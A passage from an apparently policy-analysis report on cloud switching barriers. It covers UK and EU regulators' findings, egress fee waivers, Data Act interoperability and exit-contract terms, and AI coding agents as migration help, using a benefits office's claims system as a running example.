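The regulators' reasoning resembled Farrell and Klemperer's point that the threat of losing customers can restrain a supplier. The CMA said that providers have a reason to improve their offers when customers can exercise choice. Ofcom referred to customers' ability to "credibly threaten to switch away", and argued that limits on this ability give the market leaders a degree of power over price and quality.

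For example, if moving would cost an office £90,000 and the office plans three years ahead, its supplier can charge up to £30,000 a year more than an equally good rival before leaving makes sense. If the office has already tested a second model and cut the cost of moving to £15,000, the supplier can charge only up to £5,000 a year more. The office stays in both cases, so the switching rate is zero in both, but it saves up to £25,000 a year in the second.

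Cloud suppliers' profits are some evidence that they face little threat of customers leaving. The CMA found that AWS and Microsoft had for a number of years earned returns well above their cost of capital, which is the return investors require. Ofcom traced AWS's high returns back to at least 2014. If customers could move easily, rivals would normally charge less and erode such profits. High profits can also reward a better product, though, so customers may stay because they are satisfied. The CMA calculated that if prices averaged 5% above those in a well-functioning market, British customers would be overpaying by about £500 million a year. This was an illustration of scale, not an estimate of the actual overcharge.

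Some customers design their systems specifically to avoid egress fees, and so miss out on services from other providers that might suit them better. This suggests that they are held back, because a customer that was simply content would have no reason to do it. Ofcom's customer research found that 78% of respondents wanted egress fees reduced or removed, but this is weaker evidence because few people would object to paying less.

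Both explanations are probably true of some customers. The very low switching rate does not prove that people are trapped, and the regulators did not rely on it alone. They also found that leaving would impose costs on customers, including those who are happy to stay. That finding is more useful to anyone deploying AI. The benefits office was satisfied with its claims sorter until the auditor reported, and then what mattered was how much it would cost to stop using it.

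### AI and the European investigations

The CMA also concluded that AI had not yet materially changed competition between clouds. Specialised AI computing went to a small number of customers, mainly model developers. Other customers rarely chose a cloud for its AI services, although the CMA expected those services to become more important.

A year later, on 25 June 2026, the European Commission took a different view, announcing its preliminary position that AWS and Azure should be designated "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), even though neither meets the Act's numerical thresholds (European Commission, *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, 2026). The DMA places extra obligations on gatekeepers, which are large platforms, because businesses depend on them to reach customers. The Commission had opened market investigations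 into the two services on 18 November 2025 (SCL, *European Commission says Amazon and Microsoft cloud services may fall within the*, 2026).

The Commission cited lock-in and high switching costs. It also described the two companies' AI tools and partnerships as a decisive factor when businesses buy cloud services, according to TMTPost's *欧盟委员会初步认定AWS及Azure应被列为《数字市场法》守门人*, a Chinese technology news report. It believed that demand for AI was bringing in business that largely stayed within each company's own services. The CMA and the Commission looked at different markets and evidence from different dates, so both may have been right. If the Commission is right about the present, a customer that picks a cloud for its AI model will increasingly have its files and programs there too, and will face the costs of leaving that cloud when it wants to replace the model.

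According to InternetUA's *ЄС запровадить жорсткі правила для хмарних сервісів Microsoft та Amazon* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, designation would require AWS and Microsoft to let other companies' software work with their clouds, make it easier for customers to move their data, and stop favouring their own products. AWS responded that the rules could reduce investment and innovation in Europe. Microsoft complained that the investigation had left out Google's cloud.

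Bloomberg reported in the autumn that the Commission had drafted its decision and planned to announce it in November (Stan, 2026, *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November*). By 6 December the Commission had not confirmed a designation, though two unnamed sources had told Reuters that one was coming (Pritchard, 2026, *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA*). AWS and Microsoft would have six months to comply after designation, so even a decision in December 2026 would not bind them until June 2027, several months after the Data Act's ban on switching charges takes effect.

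## Did removing data transfer fees make leaving easier?

In early 2024 the three largest cloud providers stopped charging egress fees to customers who left them entirely, while most other obstacles to leaving stayed in place. This was close to a natural experiment, since observers could compare customers' behaviour before and after the change. If the fees had been keeping many customers from leaving, many should have left once the fees were gone. Few customers used the offer, and the companies and the CMA disagree about why.

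### What it costs to move the data

Whether an egress fee matters depends on how it compares with the other costs of moving. Suppose a firm needs four engineers, each paid $100,000 a year, to spend six months rewriting and testing its programs. The work costs $200,000, however much data the firm holds. The table compares that cost with the egress fee, at the prices Sean gives for the first paid tier.

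| Data to move | Fee from Virginia ($0.090 per gigabyte) | Fee from Singapore ($0.120 per gigabyte) | Virginia fee as a share of the engineers' cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 terabytes | $9,000 | $12,000 | 4.5% |
| 1 petabyte (1,000 terabytes) | $90,000 | $120,000 | 45% |

These figures are upper limits for a single transfer, because the price per gigabyte usually falls as the monthly volume rises. At an average of $0.05 per gigabyte, transferring the petabyte would cost $50,000, a quarter of the engineers' cost.

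For most firms, then, the transfer fee is a small part of the cost of leaving. But a firm that needs one engineer for six months to move a five-petabyte film library would pay $50,000 for the engineer and $250,000 for the transfer, at $0.05 a gigabyte.

Customers' views on egress fees were similarly mixed in the CMA's *Appendix O*, and most date from before the free offers began. One customer said that the fees had never exceeded 0.5% of its monthly bill and that the main cost of switching was time and effort. Another doubted that the fees would be among the first ten things it would consider. But a customer moving from Google to AWS said the fees had influenced which data it took, and one with a lot of stored data had kept related projects with a single provider to avoid them. Jigsaw found that customers cited technical difficulties more often than fees as a reason not to switch.

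The 0.5% figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it measures what customers pay while they stay, when most of their data never leaves. A departing customer has to move all of its data. The CMA also pointed out that a customer who rules out a move because of the engineering work may never price the transfer.

Fees are a bigger burden for customers who want to use two clouds permanently than for those who switch once. A firm that copies 10 terabytes to a second cloud every day would pay up to $27,000 a month at the Virginia price. One of Jigsaw's interviewees put the egress cost of running two clouds at ten times the cost of switching once. Another felt it had to buy AWS's backup service, which lacked features it wanted, because sending copies to an outside supplier would have cost too much.

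### What the Data Act requires

The EU's Data Act has limited charges for switching cloud providers to the provider's cost since January 2024 and will ban them from January 2027. For customers who use two clouds in parallel, it has capped egress fees at the provider's cost since 12 September 2025. The 2027 ban does not cover these parallel-use transfers, and Article 34 of the Act still allows a charge for them (Stevens, 2026, *What the Data Act Actually Changes on 12 January 2027*).

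Providers responded to the Act in different ways. IBM told the CMA that it would charge EU customers cost price until the ban and nothing afterwards. It would not offer the cost price to British customers, and it uses the address of a customer's headquarters to decide whether the customer is in the EU. Civo, a small British provider, abolished all its egress fees in April 2024 without conditions. Google, AWS and Microsoft waived the fee for departing customers worldwide three years before they had to, but attached conditions.

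### The free-switching programmes

Google announced its programme on 11 January 2024, the day the Data Act came into force. AWS followed on 5 March and Microsoft on 13 March. The CMA compared their terms for its final report in July 2025, and the main differences were these:

| | Google | AWS | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer leaves one service and keeps others | Covered after a review | Covered if the whole service moves | Not covered |
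| Data covered | Data in certain storage and database products | All types, for customers holding at least 100 gigabytes | Data in Azure Storage, for moves of at least 100 gigabytes |
| When the customer gets the credit | On approval | On approval | After leaving and cancelling every subscription |
| Data that crosses more than once during the move | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Covered if the customer leaves entirely |

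All three companies gave customers 60 days to finish and required them to apply in advance. Support staff decided each case, and none described a way to dispute a refusal. AWS and Microsoft also reserved the right to change their terms.

Because of the 60-day limit, a firm that moves its data slowly could still pay most of the transfer fees. If a firm moved a petabyte out of Virginia in equal monthly portions over nine months, and the waiver covered two of those months, it would save $20,000 of the $90,000 in fees. It could ask for an extension, but it could not count on getting one when it decided whether to move. Jigsaw's interviewees described two completed switches, and both took longer than 60 days.

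AWS defended the limit, saying that 60 days was twice the 30 days the Data Act prescribes and that without a limit a customer could collect credits and keep moving data as usual without ever leaving. It also said that few customers had asked for more time. The CMA replied that AWS had compared those requests with everyone who had enquired about the programme, although presumably only approved applicants could ask for an extension.

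AWS and the CMA also disagreed about customers who run two clouds side by side during a move. AWS said these customers could spend their credits on any transfer. But AWS based the credit on how much data a customer had stored when applying, so it pays for moving that data only once. The CMA therefore considered the credit too small for customers who have to copy the same data back and forth.

AWS also required departing customers to delete everything left in the account or service, or to close the account. It said the Data Act requires full erasure after a switch. Deletion is reasonable once the new system works, but one customer told the CMA that it would leave the old environment running for a while in case the new one had problems. A benefits office that moved its claims program and deleted the old version to qualify for the credit could not return to it if it later found a fault in the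 new one.

### Why so few customers applied

AWS told the CMA that low uptake showed customers were satisfied with its data transfer service. AWS, which has more than half a million customers, called the number of monthly enquiries insignificant. Microsoft argued that customers would have made significant use of the offer if the fees had been a meaningful barrier. The CMA agreed that uptake was low compared with the number of customers, but removed the figures from its published report.

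It listed five possible reasons:

- The fee may not influence customers' decisions to switch.
- Other obstacles, such as technical ones, may keep customers in place even when the fee is gone.
- Customers may not know about the programmes.
- The conditions may exclude customers or put them off.
- Customers may need more time, since many reconsider their cloud only when a contract comes up for renewal.

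Some evidence supports the third reason. In May 2025, AWS's and Google's main egress pricing pages did not mention the free programmes, and none of the three companies had told its customers about them directly. AWS thought any sophisticated customer troubled by the fees would have heard of its programme. But it had rejected some applicants because they started moving before telling AWS, a mistake the CMA would not expect from customers who knew the rules. The CMA also found a customer that was paying standard fees to move out and did not seem to be using its provider's programme.

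The companies' records were also limited. Microsoft reported how many customers had switched under its programme, but not how many had applied, how many it had refused or whether the figure was for Britain or worldwide. Many requests to Google came from people who wanted to close a billing account and had no data to move. Google does not check whether customers complete their switch. The CMA called the uptake data inconclusive.

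Low uptake of a fee waiver can't prove that the fee is harmless. Suppose a firm would save $150,000 by moving to a rival, but the engineering would cost $200,000 and the egress fee would be $90,000, so the firm stays. When the provider waives the fee, the cost of moving falls from $290,000 to $200,000, which is still more than the firm would save. The firm stays, and a regulator would see no effect from the waiver.

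Then better tools halve the engineering cost to $100,000. Moving would now cost $190,000 with the fee, so the firm would stay, but $100,000 without it, so the firm would leave. The fee made no difference earlier only because the engineering cost alone was enough to keep the firm from moving. The CMA's Board does expect AI coding agents to reduce the work of switching, at least to a degree. If they do, the fee will become a larger share of the remaining cost.

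The low uptake suggests that few customers stay because of the fee alone. If many had been otherwise ready to leave, even a poorly advertised programme with awkward conditions would probably have attracted more of them in its first year. The interviews with customers suggest the same. This evidence doesn't show how many would leave if the fee and some of the technical obstacles were removed together.

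The departure rate doesn't cover customers who use two clouds, because the programmes excluded them. It also doesn't measure any gain in bargaining power for customers who stay.

The effect of the 2024 waivers is also hard to measure because the three largest providers changed their terms worldwide within nine weeks of one another, which left no similar group of customers still paying the fee to compare against.

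### The March 2026 decision

On 31 March 2026 the CMA explained why its Board had preferred voluntary steps to strategic market status investigations into the two companies' cloud services. The Board believed that this approach, together with an investigation of Microsoft's business software, would bring results fastest. Both companies were already taking steps on egress fees and interoperability, but the Board had seen no material progress on Microsoft's software licences. It kept the option of returning to formal powers.

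The new egress terms answered several of the CMA's criticisms of the 2024 programmes:

- Customers get at least 180 days to move. Microsoft had allowed 60 days until then, and AWS had already gone from 60 to 90.
- Microsoft now waives the fee for a customer that leaves a single Azure service, as AWS already did.
- Both companies promised to write the terms into their contracts with British customers. AWS did this at once through an addendum that applies automatically, while Microsoft undertook to do it within two months.
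- Both companies offer transfers at cost to British customers who use two clouds.

In October 2025, AWS had also clarified that customers could request credits under its programme for transfers between two clouds during a switch, and had made the programme easier to find.

Under the longer window, the firm that takes nine months to move its petabyte would save about $60,000 of the $90,000 instead of $20,000. It would still have to pay for the last three months unless it got an extension.

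Some gaps remain. Microsoft's longer window applies to British customers who use its British data centres, so a firm that keeps its files in another country may not benefit. A firm that moves only some of its applications out of a service does not seem to qualify with either company. According to The Stack's *AWS, Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword*, AWS charges cost price for other transfers only when the data is going to another provider, not when a firm sends it to its own customers.

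For customers who use two clouds, a new product may matter more than data transfer at cost price. Amazon's statement *Delivering good outcomes for UK customers* (2026) describes direct private connections between its data centres and other clouds' data centres, at a flat price with no data transfer fees. A firm that copies 10 terabytes a day could then predict its bill, which would not change with volume as long as the connection was fast enough.

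Reactions to the decision were mixed. ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon cloud practice changes spark mixed industry reaction* reported that Mark Boost, the chief executive of Civo, doubted that voluntary arrangements outside the strategic market status regime would have any real impact. Civo competes with Microsoft and Amazon, so it has an interest in tougher rules. The Balanced Economy Project, which campaigns against monopoly power, argued that large technology companies' voluntary measures are usually too general and hard to enforce. The law firm Steptoe was more positive and thought the approach was a promising sign for future dealings between companies and the regulator.

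The critics are right that the CMA has no order to enforce if a company breaks its promise. The contract terms partly make up for this because customers can enforce them, whereas the 2024 programmes depended on the provider's goodwill. But each customer has to know its rights and insist on them, perhaps against a supplier it still relies on for other services. Under binding rules, the CMA could act on behalf of all customers. The terms also cover only two companies, while the Data Act applies to every provider that serves customers in the EU.

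### The October 2026 review

On 16 October 2026, the CMA published a progress check on the changes that AWS and Microsoft had announced in March. Both companies had dropped egress fees for customers who move their data to another provider, Stanciuc reported. The regulator's remaining requests concerned other obstacles, mainly the difficulty of managing logins across clouds and building systems that can move between them. The CMA plans another update in spring 2027.

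Microsoft welcomed what it took to be a finding that its position in cloud does not warrant designation. The CMA did not go that far, since it said it would keep a full investigation under review, according to Reuters' *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers* (2026).

Both companies had agreed in March to give the CMA information on how many customers use the new schemes. Amazon's public statement, updated the day before the review, lists many new tools for working across clouds but omits the number of customers who have left or claimed a credit. In its November call for evidence, which closed on 3 December, the CMA also asked developers how easily they can switch, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. CMA Seeks Evidence on Cloud Developers’ IAM and Kubernetes Use* (2026).

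Other critics think regulators spent too long on the fees. Hogg and Bulla (2026), in *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive*, call the removal of egress fees "benignly unproductive" and want lawmakers to address how the largest providers bundle their products. Both work for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. They have a point about customers leaving, since the waivers do not seem to have increased departures much. Their argument is less convincing for customers who use two clouds, because the 2024 waivers never applied to them and the cost-price terms are still new.

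The Data Act's ban may soon provide a better test than the 2024 waivers did. From 12 January 2027, IBM's customers in the EU will pay nothing to take their data when they leave. Its British customers may well keep paying, since IBM told the CMA that it would not extend its reduced European rate to them. Both groups use the same services and face the same engineering work, so a difference in how many leave would be much better evidence of the fee's effect. But IBM has far fewer cloud customers than AWS or Microsoft, so only a large difference would be noticeable.

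## Can regulators make one cloud service stand in for another?

Free data transfer lets the benefits office move files such as scanned letters to a new cloud, but the office still has to get its claims program running there, connect it to the database and give the right officers access. Regulators have tried to reduce that work by making providers' services easier to connect and, in a few cases, more alike. How much they can require depends on the kind of service.

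### What providers owe a departing customer

Article 30 of the European Union's Data Act sets the technical duties of a provider whose customer is leaving, and Article 31 makes exceptions.

| Service | What the old provider owes |
|---|---|
| Rented servers, storage and networks (IaaS) | All reasonable measures to help the customer reach functional equivalence, including documentation, technical support and, where appropriate, tools |
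| Platforms and applications (PaaS and SaaS) with no EU standard yet | Free, open interfaces and, on request, an export of the customer's data in a structured, commonly used, machine-readable format |
| Platforms and applications with an EU standard | Free, open interfaces and, from 12 months after the standard's publication, compatibility with it |
| Services built mostly for one customer and not sold from the provider's catalogue | Open interfaces and data export, but no compatibility with standards; the ban on switching charges does not apply |
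| Trial versions for testing | None of these |

Under the Act's recitals, the explanatory text that precedes its articles, functional equivalence means that the customer should regain a minimum level of functionality, and only for features that both providers already offer. If the office's old storage service can lock a letter against deletion for seven years and the new one cannot, the old provider has no obligation for that feature. The old provider has to help with the switch, but it doesn't have to guarantee the result or rebuild anything on a rival's machines, which it cannot inspect.

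An open interface is a documented way for other software to exchange data and commands with a service. Providers of platforms and applications must offer their open interfaces on equal terms to all customers and to the new supplier, with enough information for a developer to write software that uses them. When the office changes its staff email, the new supplier's software could use the interface to fetch messages and calendars, but no one is required to make the office's automatic filing rules work in the new program.

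The duty weakens as services become more specialised because different providers' services have less in common. One rented server works much like another of the same size, so the old provider can help without knowing what the customer uses it for. People often choose an application because it does something its rivals don't. With an application, the provider also owns more of what the customer relies on, and Article 30 does not require it to hand over trade secrets or develop new technology.

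This makes sense as law, but the strongest duty applies to basic services, where customers need it least because those services are the easiest to leave. Customers who depend on proprietary services are entitled only to an interface and an export file.

Article 34 extends the rules on interfaces, exports and standards to customers who use two clouds at once, but not Article 30's duty on IaaS providers to help.

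### Moving a server, a database and a set of permissions

Suppose the benefits office moves from AWS to Azure and takes three things with it.

The claims program runs on a virtual machine, a computer that exists only in software. Its disk is moved as a single file containing the operating system, the program and its settings. The recitals list virtual machines among the "digital assets" that customers may take with them. The office's engineers may have to convert the file to a format that Azure accepts and install drivers, the small programs that let an operating system use its disks and network. They also choose a machine of similar size and rewrite the firewall rules. The program then starts as before, but it can't connect to its database because the address it uses no longer works.

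That database is managed, meaning the provider installs, updates and backs up the software. If the office chose PostgreSQL, a free database program available on every large cloud, its engineers can export the tables and load them into Azure's version. Most of the program's queries will work unchanged, but the engineers must set up the backups, login method and any add-ons again. Copying two terabytes at one gigabit a second takes about four and a half hours, and officers will be adding claims during the copy. The office can either close the system overnight or keep copying changes until the two databases match.

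A database that only AWS sells would be much harder to replace. The office could still export every claim, but the engineers would have to rewrite the queries and perhaps rearrange the tables. A managed database includes software as well as machines, so AWS would have to provide an interface and an export, but would not have to help the office achieve functional equivalence. According to the recitals, two databases that look alike may still be different types of service, and the Act's switching rules are designed for moves within one type.

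The office also has an access-control policy, which sets what each person and program may do. One rule is that nobody outside the specialist team may open medical letters. On AWS, an administrator can write this as an explicit denial, which overrides any permission granted elsewhere. Azure administrators generally grant roles and cannot simply write their own denials. A role granted over a group of files also applies to everything inside the group. The engineers therefore have to rearrange the letters so that no general role covers the medical ones.

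The Act also treats settings for access rights as digital assets, so the office can export its old rules. But Azure cannot apply rules written for AWS, so the export is useful mainly as a list of what the new rules should achieve.

Mistakes in permissions are also harder to notice. If the engineers install the wrong driver, the server fails to start, but if they give a clerk too much access, everything still works, and the office may learn of the error only when the clerk opens a letter about somebody's illness.

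### Voluntary codes and missing standards

The EU first tried to make switching easier through voluntary codes of conduct. Its 2018 regulation on the free flow of non-personal data required the Commission to encourage the industry to write them. A working group of providers and customers, known as SWIPO (from "switching cloud providers and porting data"), wrote one code for IaaS and another for SaaS. The codes dealt largely with what a provider should tell its customers about leaving, such as the steps involved and the formats available. Uptake was limited, and the EU's legislators gave this as one reason for the binding duties in the Data Act.

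According to the recitals, the market's adoption of cloud standards from an earlier coordination effort, which ended in 2016, was also limited. Even a widely adopted code like SWIPO's would have left most of the work to the customer. Knowing AWS's export formats before signing would have helped the benefits office, but the office would still have had to rewrite its permissions.

The Data Act gives the Commission stronger tools. The Commission can ask the European standards bodies to write harmonised standards, or adopt common specifications itself based on open specifications. It then lists them in a central repository, which starts the 12-month period for platforms and applications. These standards must cover how services behave as well as whether they can read each other's data.

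Under Article 35, the Commission "may" do this, but it has no deadline. In March 2026, Microsoft and AWS still described using such standards as a future step. The iTeh Standards catalogue, which lists standards by the EU law they relate to, includes a draft under the Data Act on trusted data transactions, which concern organisations that share data with one another, not customers who change cloud provider. If the Commission listed a first standard for cloud databases in January 2027, providers would not have to comply until January 2028. Until a standard exists for a service, its customers have only the interface and the export.

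Progress will probably stay slow because, according to the recitals, standards should cover specific types of service, and large providers sell many types. AWS, for example, has published details of its export formats for more than 200 services.

### Britain's voluntary route

Britain has relied on promises instead. The CMA's decision lists, company by company, the interoperability steps that accompanied the March 2026 fee changes.

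Both companies agreed to connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's, and to consider links to other clouds. This saves customers much of the engineering needed to join two clouds' networks. AWS's version was to start in London, with a free allowance. If the office moved in stages, with the program already in Azure and the database still in AWS, a direct link would let the two exchange data over a dedicated route, but it would not translate anything between the two clouds.

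Customers and rivals also get a clear process for requesting technical information and features. AWS already had one, and Microsoft promised to create one for competing clouds and independent software companies within six months. In a fact sheet on its commitments, Microsoft promised to assess requests consistently and explain how it evaluates them, but it did not promise to grant them. The process may still help the regulator, because both companies agreed to give the CMA information on the requests they receive. If many customers ask for the same connection and none gets it, the CMA will have evidence that it would otherwise have had to collect itself.

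Microsoft also promised to give British customers any standard it adopts under the Data Act, once the EU has formally published it. AWS agreed to work with the CMA toward the same goal. This could spare Britain from writing its own standards, but it will have little effect until the EU has some.

The interoperability promises are weaker than those on fees. Tech Policy Press' *UK cloud regulator opts for voluntary commitments, launches Microsoft investigation* calls the whole set of commitments non-binding. Both companies agreed to write their fee terms into British contracts, but the CMA's lists include no similar terms for interoperability. Some of the steps were not new concessions. AWS, for example, had already published its export formats because the Data Act required it. The Open Cloud Coalition, an industry group whose members include Google, urged the CMA to act swiftly if the companies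 fell short, according to The Stack.

Stanciuc reported that by October both companies had linked their data centres directly to rivals' and opened their request routes. The CMA still wanted two changes, simpler logins across clouds and systems that are easier to move. In the benefits office's move, the first corresponds to the permissions and the second to the parts of the program that work only on AWS.

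In November 2025 AWS announced a feature that lets a program running on AWS prove its identity to an outside service, so Azure could recognise the office's claims program without a separate password. Somebody would still have to decide what the program may do in Azure and write the rules in Azure's terms.

The CMA's November call for evidence covers two related subjects, access controls and Kubernetes. Kubernetes runs on all the large clouds, so a program packaged for it can move with most of its instructions unchanged. But the program still needs the cloud's permission to read stored files, and each cloud grants that permission in its own way. Even a customer that uses Kubernetes may therefore have to redo its access rules when it switches clouds. Responses to the call may show how much time developers spend on this, which the CMA would need to know before asking for a particular remedy.

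Interoperability would not help a customer whose obstacle is the price of Microsoft's software on other clouds. The CMA is pursuing that pricing problem separately. In October it proposed to give Microsoft strategic market status in business software, and it expects a final decision by February 2027, according to Stanciuc. The consultation on the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) has closed.

### Does a common standard hold back better services?

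Requiring providers to make their services alike could make the services worse. A committee may take years to agree on a standard, and the best products may have changed by then. Providers might hold back a new feature because the standard does not cover it, or invest less in features that rivals can soon match. A standard that covers only what every cloud can already do might also favour the least capable clouds. The customers who spoke to the CMA after its 2025 inquiry shared some of this concern. They valued the new products that AWS and Microsoft offer and wanted solutions that preserved them.

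As written, the Data Act avoids most of this. Its recitals leave providers free to compete with new and improved features, and Article 35 requires standards to leave room for technical advances. If the EU adopted a standard for databases and AWS then invented a better way to search scanned letters, AWS could sell it at once. An office that used it would be harder to move to another provider than one that kept to the standard features.

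The reply is a convincing defence of the Act, but it also shows how little the Act can do about lock-in. A provider that is free to add distinctive features can keep giving customers new reasons to depend on it. A regulator could prevent this only by limiting those features, and the objection would then have real force.

Standards seem most promising for features that rarely decide which cloud a customer picks, such as how AWS words its permissions or formats its activity logs. But a common permissions format that left out AWS's explicit denials would remove a useful safeguard, while one that included them would require Azure to offer something its customers generally cannot use now. A format that flagged the rules it could not translate would avoid both problems, though customers would have to deal with those rules by hand.

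Kubernetes shows that a common system can spread without a mandate. Google released it as open-source software in 2014, and AWS, which already sold its own system for running containers, added a Kubernetes service in 2018. Customers wanted it, and providers could still compete on price and on the services around it. The limited uptake of the SWIPO codes suggests that regulators can't rely on such cases. Nobody can yet test the objection against the Data Act's standards for platforms and applications, because there are none for providers to comply with. Compliance may also cost small providers proportionally more, since one with thirty staff would have to meet the same standard as AWS.

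### AI agents as migration labour

If software could cheaply convert programs from one cloud to another, customers would need common standards less. The CMA's Board expects AI coding agents to do some of this work, and they are well suited to parts of it, such as converting queries from one database's dialect to another. That task is repetitive, the old program shows what the result should be, and an agent can run the new version and correct its own errors.

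The CMA gave no estimate of the saving. The Microsoft migration tool it cited, released in November 2025, is mainly for moving customers from their own machines into Azure. The Board expected such tools to help later with switching between clouds. By October 2026 both companies offered AI tools that help with a move, but the CMA still asked them to make systems more portable. This is weak evidence against the Board's expectation, because the CMA was judging the companies' actions, not measuring how long moves take.

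The saving may be smaller than it first appears. Suppose the office's move takes 40 days of engineers' time, 20 for rewriting and 20 for testing and the changeover. An agent that does 80% of the rewriting cuts that part to four days and the whole move to 24, a saving of 40%. If the agent also halves the time for testing and the changeover, the move takes 14 days. The office still has to retrain its staff and pay for two clouds while both are running.

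Testing matters most for permissions. AWS has released a tool that helps coding assistants draft access rules, which customers then refine. An agent that translates the office's rules might produce a set that lets every officer work and passes ordinary tests, yet gives some people too much access. To check for that, somebody has to try things that should fail, such as opening a medical letter from a clerk's account. An agent can run those checks too, but the office has to tell it who should be kept out, and the office may never have written that down.

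Agents also depend on accurate documentation. Customers and rival providers had asked the CMA for complete and standardised public documentation, and Amazon says AWS now publishes every page of its documentation in a format that software can read easily. The Data Act's duties to publish interfaces and data formats may therefore be more useful than its drafters expected. An agent could do most of a conversion overnight using an export file that once saved an engineer a few days.

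A cloud provider gains from an agent that brings customers in and loses from one that helps them leave, so the best tools for leaving AWS will probably come from its rivals or from independent companies. A provider's own agent might also build new programs around that provider's special services, which would make them harder to move later. Before its next update, the CMA could ask for records of how long comparable moves take with and without an agent, because the usage figures promised by AWS and Microsoft will not show how much time an agent saves.

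## Which contract terms give a customer a workable exit?

Even if engineers or AI agents could move the benefits office's systems quickly, the office still needs its old provider to keep the service running during the move and to hand over the data. The contract should require both. Since September 2025, Article 25 of the European Union's Data Act has prescribed much of what cloud contracts must include about these obligations.

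### The Data Act's timetable

A provider may not require more than two months' notice. When the notice ends, a transition period of up to 30 days begins, and the contract stays in force throughout. The provider must give reasonable help to the customer and any contractor the customer brings in. It must take due care to keep the customer's work going and disclose any known risks to continuity. After the transition, the customer has at least another 30 days to collect its data. The provider then erases everything, as long as the move has succeeded.

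If a provider considers a 30-day transition technically unfeasible, it must explain why within 14 working days of the customer's request, and it can propose one of up to seven months. The customer can also extend the transition once, for as long as it thinks suits its purposes, and the Act sets no maximum.

The table shows what this would mean for the benefits office if it were in the EU, the Act covered its hosted model as well as its storage, and the office gave notice on 1 February 2027. In the last column, the office has chosen a twelve-week transition.

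| Step | Ordinary timetable | Provider shows 30 days is unfeasible | Office extends the transition itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice given | 1 February | 1 February | 1 February |
| Provider's deadline to object | 19 February | 19 February | 19 February |
| Transition begins | 1 April | 1 April | 1 April |
| Transition ends | 1 May | 1 November at the latest | 24 June |
| Earliest end of data retrieval | 31 May | 1 December at the latest | 24 July |

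In the earlier example, the office needed twelve weeks beyond its notice period, and 36,000 claims piled up. Under the ordinary timetable, the old sorter would run until 1 May and the backlog would be about 23,000. If the office used its own right to extend that timetable, the old sorter would run until the new one was ready and there would be no backlog. Meanwhile, its clerks could sort the claims written in limited English.

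The ordinary timetable allows three months from notice to the end of the service. One of the two completed moves described to the CMA took about three months, so it would just have fit if the customer had started work on the day it gave notice. The other took about four months and would have needed an extension. The supermarket and the financial institution expected to need a year or more, so for them the customer's own right to extend the timetable is probably the most valuable term in Article 25.

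A customer can extend the transition period only once, so it should ask for more time than it expects to need. The extra time should cost little because the contract ends when the move is complete, though Article 25 does not specify who decides when the move is complete. A customer can also do much of the work before it gives notice.

A customer's notice can say that it is switching to another provider, moving its data to its own machines, or only having the data erased. If it chooses erasure, the contract ends with the notice period and there is no transition. An office that is going back to using clerks instead of an AI system should therefore ask to bring its files in-house.

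The customer has to do some of the work whatever the contract says. According to the Act's recitals, the old provider extracts the data in a machine-readable format, and the customer and its new provider load it into the new system. The old provider may charge for extra help if the customer agreed to the price in advance. The retrieval period doesn't keep the old program running. If the office discovered on 20 May that a folder of letters was missing, it could still retrieve the folder but could no longer sort claims on the old system.

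A customer can learn much about how hard it would be to leave before signing a contract. The provider must list every category of data the customer can take and every category it withholds as a trade secret. It must also identify any services that are very complex or costly to leave, or that nobody can leave without significant disruption. A buyer choosing between two products could ask both suppliers for this information at no cost.

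### Leaving before a fixed term ends

Cloud customers often sign for several years, and lawyers disagree about whether Article 25 of the Data Act lets them terminate early. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reads the Act as giving customers a right to terminate whatever the contract says, even if they signed before September 2025. Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* finds it unclear whether customers can end a fixed-term contract early or can only demand that their data be transferred.

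DLA Piper's reading seems to fit the text better. The Act treats the contract as over once the switch succeeds, and its recitals allow proportionate early termination penalties in fixed-term contracts. Allowing such penalties in a chapter on switching would make little sense if a customer that switched still had to serve out its term.

Point Nine's *The Right to Switch under the EU Data Act* accepts that customers have this right but objects to it. Point Nine, which invests in software start-ups, gives the example of a seller that negotiates a three-year term with a business customer, only for the customer to be able to leave on two months' notice. It sees a case for protecting consumers from unfair contracts, but not for overriding deals between experienced companies. A young company may well have hired staff on the strength of that three-year contract. But the early termination penalty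 exists to protect the seller against this kind of loss, so the objection comes down to how large the penalty can be.

The size of the penalty for leaving early can determine whether a customer has a workable exit. Suppose a service costs £100,000 for a single year, and an office gets it for £90,000 a year by signing for three. After the first year, the office wants to switch to a rival that charges £80,000 a year, which would save it £20,000 over the remaining two years. If the penalty takes back the first year's discount, the office pays £10,000 and still saves £10,000, before the cost of the move. If the penalty is half of the remaining fees, the office pays £90,000, and the rival would have to charge less than £45,000 a year for switching to save money. If the office owes all the remaining fees, it would save nothing even if the rival were free.

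The Act does not define "proportionate". A provider that can rent the same servers to another customer loses much less than the remaining fees, so a penalty equal to those fees looks hard to justify for a standard service. It would be easier to defend if the provider had bought equipment just for the departing customer. Goodwin's *Navigating the EU Data Act* (2025) lists termination fees and discount clawbacks among the open questions, and predicts that enforcement will focus on terms that discourage customers from switching.

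Committed spend agreements can have the same effect without mentioning termination. If the office had promised to spend £270,000 over three years and left after spending £90,000, the provider could bill it for the remaining £180,000. The ban on switching charges would not help, because the Act does not count ordinary service fees as switching charges. The office might argue that the bill was really a termination penalty and had to be proportionate, but Greenberg Traurig notes that the Act does not explain how a penalty relates to the fees a customer would otherwise have owed. A customer can settle the matter before signing by negotiating a clause that cancels the rest of the commitment when it switches, or a penalty that shrinks every month.

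### Custom-built and test services

The Act's exception for services built mostly for one customer lifts the ban on switching charges, but not the Article 25 timetable. A ministry with a custom-built case system would therefore have the same notice, transition and retrieval periods as other customers, but its supplier could charge for the handover. The ministry should agree that price while suppliers are still competing for the contract.

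The exemption for trial versions covers only testing for a limited time, but it could affect the benefits office if the office started with a pilot. Pilots often grow, and six months later officers may be using the sorter to decide real claims. The office could then argue that the sorter was no longer a test version, but it would have to make that case to a supplier it was trying to leave. Signing a full contract before the first real claim would avoid this dispute.

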